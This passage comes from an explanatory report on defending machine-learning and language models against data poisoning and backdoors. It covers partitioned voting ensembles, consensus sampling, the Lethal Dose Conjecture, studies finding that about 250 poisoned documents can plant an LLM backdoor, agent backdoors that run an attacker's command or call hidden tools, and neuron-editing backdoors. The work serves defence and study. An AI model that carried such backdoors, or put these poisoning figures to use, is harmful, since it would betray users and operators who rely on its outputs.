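Suppose a backdoored model gives a harmful answer with 90% probability, while two safe models would each give it with 0.1% probability. With *s* = 2, the chance that a round produces and accepts this answer is 0.1%, and the chance over four rounds is at most 0.4%. In general, the probability of harmful output over *R* rounds is at most *R* times the average for the safest *s* models. To defeat this bound, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than *k* − *s* models.

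A defender could combine the theorem, which does not involve training data, with partitioning. If each model is trained on a separate part of the data, *r* changes to the data affect at most *r* models, and the bound applies with *s* = *k* − *r*. This requires the unaffected models to respond safely to the trigger.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the method works poorly for long answers. Even harmless models may assign very different probabilities to the same long text, in which case the system almost always abstains. The method is better suited to short or tightly constrained answers.

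Narang, Tajdini and colleagues encountered this problem in *Defense via Consensus* (July 2026), which cites Ghitu and Wicker. In one of their tests, consensus sampling abstained on every request under the strict assumption that only one model was safe. Their own method uses agreement at each token instead. They fine-tune one model on the data from each source, such as a vendor, and combine the models so that a token becomes likely only if all of them support it. They then train a fresh model on answers generated by the combined models.

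In a test with two data sources, a separate model was trained on each. Each model learned to begin answers with a different unwanted word, and both learned to end with a joke. The final model ended 94.1% of 320 answers with a joke and never produced either unwanted word. Because it is a single model, it also avoids the long waiting times of a voting ensemble.

This method does not certify individual answers, because the final model learns from text that every source may have influenced. Narang and colleagues did not test sources that adapt their data to the defence. One attacker posing as several sources could also create false agreement.

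Their reason for working with sources also shows a limit of Ghitu and Wicker's budgets. A malicious vendor can corrupt every example it supplies, which may be thousands, while the certificates for preference training cover at most nine corrupted examples. A voting ensemble could address this by assigning all of a vendor's data to the same base model. The defender could then apply the DPA proof by counting corrupted vendors instead of corrupted examples, provided the defender knows which vendor supplied each example.

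## The limits of the guarantee

A partitioned ensemble can certify a prediction against at most half as many changes to the training data as it has base models. Each base model needs enough data to be accurate, so the amount of poisoning the defence can cover is limited by how many examples each one needs. The guarantee also depends on assumptions about the attacker and does not cover backdoors that enter the models by means other than poisoned training data.

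### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit for every defence against poisoning, whether or not it uses voting. Suppose that even the most data-efficient learner needs *n* clean examples to classify a test input accurately. According to the conjecture, no defence that trains on *N* examples can stay accurate if an attacker can poison more than roughly *N*/*n* of them.

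More precisely, let *n* be the smallest number of clean examples with which some learner gives the correct answer with at least a fixed probability, such as 90%. The conjecture is that for every learner there is an attack that makes it no more accurate than guessing, and that the average number of changes in this attack is at most

$$C \cdot \frac{N}{n}$$

The constant *C* does not depend on *N* or *n*. Wang and colleagues do not give its value, so the conjecture describes only how the limit grows. They assume that the attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can insert and delete examples. They also exclude learners that ignore their training data, such as a model that always answers "3", because poisoning cannot affect them.

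The guarantee sets a separate limit on poisoning for each test input. On MNIST, a "1" is usually easier to learn than a "6", an "8" or a "9", so its classification should withstand more poisoning.

Intuitively, if an attacker poisons *N*/*n* of the *N* examples, a random sample of *n* examples contains one poisoned example on average. A learner that needs *n* examples therefore cannot count on finding a clean sample of that size.

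Wang and colleagues also give a more general argument, which considers two possible sources of training data that imply different correct answers for the test input but differ in only 1% of the examples they produce. A learner needs at least on the order of 100 examples to tell them apart, because a much smaller sample will probably contain none that differ. An attacker can make data from one source look exactly like data from the other by replacing about 1% of it. As the sources become more alike, the learner needs more clean data and the attacker needs fewer changes.

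They worked this out for three kinds of task:

- **Naming groups.** The learner can already sort the inputs perfectly into *k* groups and only has to learn each group's label. This takes on the order of *k* examples, and an attack takes on the order of *N*/*k* changes.
- **Memorising.** The *m* possible inputs have nothing in common, so the learner has to see each one to know its label. This takes on the order of *m* examples, and an attack takes on the order of *N*/*m* changes.
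- **Separating clouds of points.** Each class forms a round cloud, and the correct label is that of the nearest centre. Here the proof gives only a minimum for *n*. The true number can be much larger if the test input is almost equally far from two centres.

The conjecture cannot hold for every task, because it fails when labels are very noisy. Suppose a task has a single input, labelled correctly in 51% of the examples and given the same wrong label in the other 49%. A learner needs about 4,100 examples to find the correct label with 90% probability. With a million examples, *N*/*n* is only about 240. But the correct label would lead by about 20,000 examples, so an attacker would need about that many changes to overturn a simple majority. This discrepancy grows as the two labels get closer in frequency, so no constant *C* can cover every case. The conjecture is a more plausible guide for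 tasks such as reading digits, where almost all labels are correct.

### Why voting would be close to optimal

Where the conjecture holds, DPA is optimal up to a constant factor. Suppose the defender makes each part just large enough for an accurate base model, which gives *N*/*n* parts. If a share *p<sub>c</sub>* of the base models votes for the correct label and a share *p<sub>j</sub>* for its strongest rival, the certified radius is about

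$$r \approx \frac{p_c - p_j}{2} \cdot \frac{N}{n}$$

Both this radius and the conjectured limit are proportional to *N*/*n*. A better defence could multiply the radius by some factor but could not make it grow faster with the size of the dataset. Finite Aggregation and Run-Off Election improve the radius in this way.

With a dataset of 50,000 examples and a learner that needs 500, the defender can train 100 base models. If 70 vote for the correct label and 20 for the runner-up, the radius is 25 changes, or 0.05% of the dataset. A unanimous vote raises it to only 50 changes, or 0.1%. Under the conjecture, the limit for any defence is 100 times *C*. If *C* were 2, some attack with an average of 200 changes or fewer would defeat every possible defence.

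With 100,000 examples, the defender could train 200 base models on 500 examples each. If they voted in the same proportions, the radius would be 50 changes, twice as many as before but still 0.05% of the dataset.

### Learners that need less data

To certify against a larger percentage of poisoned examples, the defender needs a learner that is accurate with fewer training examples. If 250 examples per model were enough in the example above, the original 50,000 could be split among 200 base models, and the radius would rise from 25 to 50.

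Wang and colleagues tested this with stronger data augmentation, which creates altered versions of each training image, for instance by rotating it or changing its colours. The base models needed half as much data to reach the same accuracy as before on CIFAR-10, and a quarter to a third as much on the traffic signs. The researchers then split the data into more parts, keeping the base models' accuracy the same. At similar certified accuracy, the ensemble could withstand about twice as many changes on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on the traffic signs.

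They attribute the gain to augmentation, but they also used smaller training batches and trained for three times as many epochs on CIFAR-10 and five times as many on the traffic signs. Some of the gain may come from the longer training.

In a second test, Wang and colleagues examined the nearest-neighbour defences of Jia and colleagues, which had withstood far more poisoning than DPA in cases where low accuracy was acceptable. These defences compare images using a fixed description of their edges that does not depend on the training data. When Wang and colleagues gave DPA's base models the same description, DPA performed about as well. The advantage had come from knowledge of images built into the learner rather than from a better way of resisting poisoning.

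### Accuracy and computing time on ImageNet

Splitting the data reduces accuracy much more on a difficult task. Wang and Feizi measured this effect on their small-image version of ImageNet. The fourth column of the table shows how often the correct label was among the ensemble's top 100 choices, which they used as an example of an easier task.

| Parts | Ensemble accuracy | Accuracy of one base model | Correct label in top 100 | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 images | Largest possible radius |
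|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (single network) | 52.5% | 52.5% | 97.0% | 5.3 hours | 14 seconds | 0 |
| 3 | 35.9% | 32.9% | 92.7% | 3.7 hours | 27 seconds | 1 |
| 4 | 32.1% | 24.0% | 92.0% | 3.3 hours | 30 seconds | 2 |
| 7 | 26.0% | 18.6% | 88.7% | 3.0 hours | 45 seconds | 3 |
| 9 | 23.6% | 15.4% | 86.9% | 2.9 hours | 56 seconds | 4 |
| 16 | 18.3% | 10.9% | 83.2% | 2.9 hours | 78 seconds | 8 |

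With 16 parts, the ensemble loses about two-thirds of the single network's accuracy, and its certificates still cover at most eight changes, or 0.0006% of the training images.

Wang and Feizi made training faster by narrowing the base models, dividing the width of each layer by the square root of the number of parts. The work in most layers grows with the square of the width, so 16 networks that are a quarter as wide should need about as much calculation as one full-width network. During training, each image also passes through only one of these networks.

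To classify a new image, the ensemble has to run all of its networks. With 16 parts, this took almost six times as long as running the single network, although in theory it should take no longer. Some components of a network shrink only in proportion to its width, including the last layer, which scores the 1,000 classes. The slowdown should therefore be smaller for tasks with fewer classes.

Most of the lost accuracy comes from training each base model on less data, and from the shorter training that goes with it. Little of it comes from using narrower networks. With four parts, the base models were half as wide as the single network. When Wang and Feizi trained one network of this smaller width on all the images, it reached 50.7%, but a base model trained on a quarter of them reached only 24.0%.

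Voting recovered only between 3 and 8 percentage points of this loss, so the base models must already be fairly accurate. Wang and Feizi recommend estimating the number of parts by dividing the dataset size by the number of examples a learner needs for the desired accuracy, which is again *N*/*n*. A defender can find *n* by training single networks on small fractions of the data, which takes much less computation than training whole ensembles. One base model for the 16-part ensemble took about 12 minutes to train.

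### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Earlier studies of data poisoning assumed that the attacker controls a percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success on a language model depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the data.

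Researchers pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using more text for larger models, as is usual. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data to plant a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish after a trigger. They repeated each run with three random seeds, which gave 72 models in total.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. This may be because larger models learn from fewer examples, which makes up for the larger amount of clean text. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

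The number 250 applies to one simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

More complicated behaviours seem to need more examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to make an agent call a hidden tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, whatever their share of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000 examples. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained agents with a backdoor that makes them run an attacker's command. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents in the pretraining data, the backdoor worked on only 1.4% of prompts, even though one success in 32 attempts at a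 prompt was enough to count.

The number may also vary between models. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to two simple kinds of poisoning depends on its size and how far its training has progressed.

### What a certificate against 250 documents would take

If attackers need a roughly fixed number of documents, a guarantee stated as a count is more useful than one stated as a percentage. A prediction with a radius of 250 would be safe from 250 inserted documents in a dataset of any size. A larger dataset would also let the defender train more base models on parts of the same size, while the number of documents the attacker needs would stay about the same.

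However, a radius of 250 requires at least 500 base models, all of which agree. If the defender split the 260 billion tokens used for the largest model in the 2025 experiments into 500 parts, each part would hold 520 million. Those experiments used about 20 tokens per parameter, so each part would be enough for a model with 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth of the original size. The defender could train larger models on too little text, but would then have to run 500 of them for every token. If the attacker altered existing documents instead of adding new ones, each altered document would count as two changes, and the defender would need at least 1,000 base models.

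The proof also assumes that one document is enough to control a base model, but 100 documents were too few to plant the backdoor in any of the models tested. If every base model needed more than 100, an attacker would need over 25,000 documents to control a majority of 500 models. This figure is an extrapolation, not a guarantee, because the base models would be much smaller than those tested and a better attack might need fewer documents.

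It is unclear whether any developer has pretrained large language models on separate parts of the data to defend against backdoors. Ghitu and Wicker split only the fine-tuning data.

### A poisoned starting model

Base models need much less data when they start from a pretrained model, but a backdoor in the pretrained model can affect the whole ensemble.

Suppose a defender fine-tunes 500 copies of a backdoored model on separate parts of a clean dataset. When the trigger appears, all 500 models may choose the attacker's answer, with a certified radius of about 250. The certificate is valid, because that many changes to the fine-tuning data could not alter the answer, but it does not cover a backdoor that was in the model before fine-tuning.

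Partitioning helps only against attacks through the dataset, but in practice a company that builds a coding agent might download a checkpoint as well. Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft discussed both routes of attack in November 2026.

Fine-tuning on clean data may not remove the backdoor either. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for three models, then trained each model on clean data in three stages. The backdoor worked on 13.1% of prompts for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for the 1.7-billion model and 92.7% for the 4-billion model, again with 32 attempts per prompt. The largest model's rate had been 92.0% after the first clean stage, so the later two did not weaken the backdoor. These figures are for a trigger that occurs naturally in users' requests. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the rate for the largest model was 10.5%.

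PECAN's evasion certificates can still help, because they apply to the finished base model regardless of how the backdoor got into it. But the defender would need such certificates for large language models and realistic triggers, which is difficult.

A defender could also use several starting models. Suppose 100 base models are fine-tuned from ten suppliers' models, ten from each, and the winner gets 70 votes and the strongest rival 20. One poisoned starting model controls ten votes, which can reduce the lead from 50 to 30. By the same argument as in the DPA proof, the answer is then safe against that poisoned model and 15 changes to the fine-tuning data together, compared with 25 changes if every starting model is clean. This works only if the suppliers' models don't share a backdoor, which they might if they were all trained on the same poisoned web pages.

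### Attackers who control training or the stored models

A contractor who trains the ensemble can ignore the method, for example by training every base model on the same poisoned data. The defender would see a unanimous vote, but the radius calculated from it would not be a valid guarantee.

An attacker can also alter the models after training. The Lazarus technique plants a backdoor without retraining by editing fewer than ten neurons, according to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026). Pogorelec reports that an attacker could get access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, so models a company trains itself are also at risk. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

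Editing one base model in a voting ensemble does no more damage than one change to the training data can, because it affects only one vote. If the training data are clean, a radius of 25 therefore also covers edits to any 25 base models. However, companies usually store such models together, so an attacker who can edit one can probably edit them all.

Microsoft recommends comparing each model with its original before deployment and after every update. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, while implanting a backdoor tends to make large changes to a few groups of weights. AI agents can find suspicious edits when asked to look for them, but reliable detection requires the original weights.

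Edits to stored models are easier to detect in partitioned ensembles, because their proof already requires repeatable training. A defender who has trusted copies of the data, the code and any starting model can retrain a base model and check that the result is identical to the stored version, as it should be. If an attacker had edited 26 of 100 base models, retraining ten chosen at random would have about a 96% chance of exposing at least one of the edits.

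### Triggers and poisoning outside the stated limits

Trigger sets that are easy to analyse mathematically may leave out realistic triggers. For example, a sticker on a photographed road sign can cover thousands of pixels and look different from different angles.

The more effective trigger that Hu and colleagues tested was text that could occur naturally in users' requests. The attacker doesn't have to alter such a request, so a plain DPA radius calculated on it is enough and the defender doesn't need a trigger set. But the defender has to calculate the radius on requests that contain the trigger. If the test set has none, the certified accuracy on it could be high while all the triggered requests are unprotected.

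Some certificates can still hold when the attacker poisons more data than the defender planned for. If the defender planned for ten changes and the attacker makes 15, predictions with a radius of 15 or more are still safe. The others have no guarantee, although many may stay the same in practice.

For data from the web, a realistic attack may be too large to certify against. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text of Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a large public dataset for pretraining language models. To certify against insertions amounting to 0.27% of the data, even a unanimous ensemble would need parts of at most about 185 examples, or about 93 if the attacker altered existing examples, as in the Wikipedia case. A model that hasn't been pretrained can learn few tasks from so few examples.

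### Attacks that force abstentions

Forcing an abstention can take far fewer changes than forcing a wrong answer. If the ensemble abstains whenever the radius is smaller than the poisoning budget *B*, and a prediction starts with a radius of *r*, an abstention takes as few as

$$r - B + 1$$

changes, while changing the answer takes at least *r* + 1. With a radius of 12 and a budget of 10, three well-placed changes can cause an abstention, but a different answer would take at least 13. A larger budget prevents more wrong answers, but it also makes abstentions easier to cause.

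An attacker who only wants PECAN to abstain may not need to poison any training data. A base model abstains if its answer varies across the trigger set, so the attacker can look for an alteration that brings the input close to the point where many base models change their answers. This alteration does not have to belong to the trigger set. PECAN's theorem limits which wrong answers an attacker can cause, but it does not prevent an attacker from causing an abstention with any input that looks unusual enough.

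Consensus sampling, the method for language models that accepts an answer only if it is plausible under enough models, has a similar weakness. If the defender assumes that just one model is safe, acceptance depends on the lowest probability that any model gives the answer. A sabotaged model that gives every answer a probability of zero would make the system abstain every time.

Attacks that make the ensemble abstain matter most when a decision cannot wait. A driver-assistance system that abstains at a stop sign still has to brake or keep going. An attacker could also make a malware filter abstain on thousands of unusual but harmless files, leaving its analysts no time to review the dangerous ones.

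### What to do when the ensemble abstains

The simplest fallback is human review, which works only if abstentions are much rarer than they were in PECAN's malware test. Limiting how many undecided files one sender can submit would make it harder to flood the reviewers. The defender can also treat a sudden rise in the abstention rate as a possible sign of an attack.

Another option is to block every file the ensemble cannot certify. This stops the attacker's malware but also blocks many harmless files, which may be the attacker's goal.

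Letting a second model decide when the ensemble abstains can undo the protection. If the undefended detector had classified the files on which PECAN abstained, a total of 377 to 694 of every 1,000 malware files with the trigger would have evaded detection, instead of 22. The ensemble's own majority vote is a better fallback, since only about 255 evaded detection when Zhang and colleagues did not let PECAN abstain. A model trained on a small, carefully checked dataset might do better still, because the attacker would have no influence over it.

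For agents, the safest fallback is often to do nothing until a person approves the action. Microsoft recommends requiring human approval for tool calls that could do serious harm, running the agent's code in an isolated environment, restricting its network access and giving it only the permissions it needs. Hu and colleagues also consider checks on an agent's actions more practical than relying on clean training data. These measures don't prove anything about the model's answers, but they can limit the damage from a backdoor whether it came from the fine-tuning data, the starting model or an edit to the weights.
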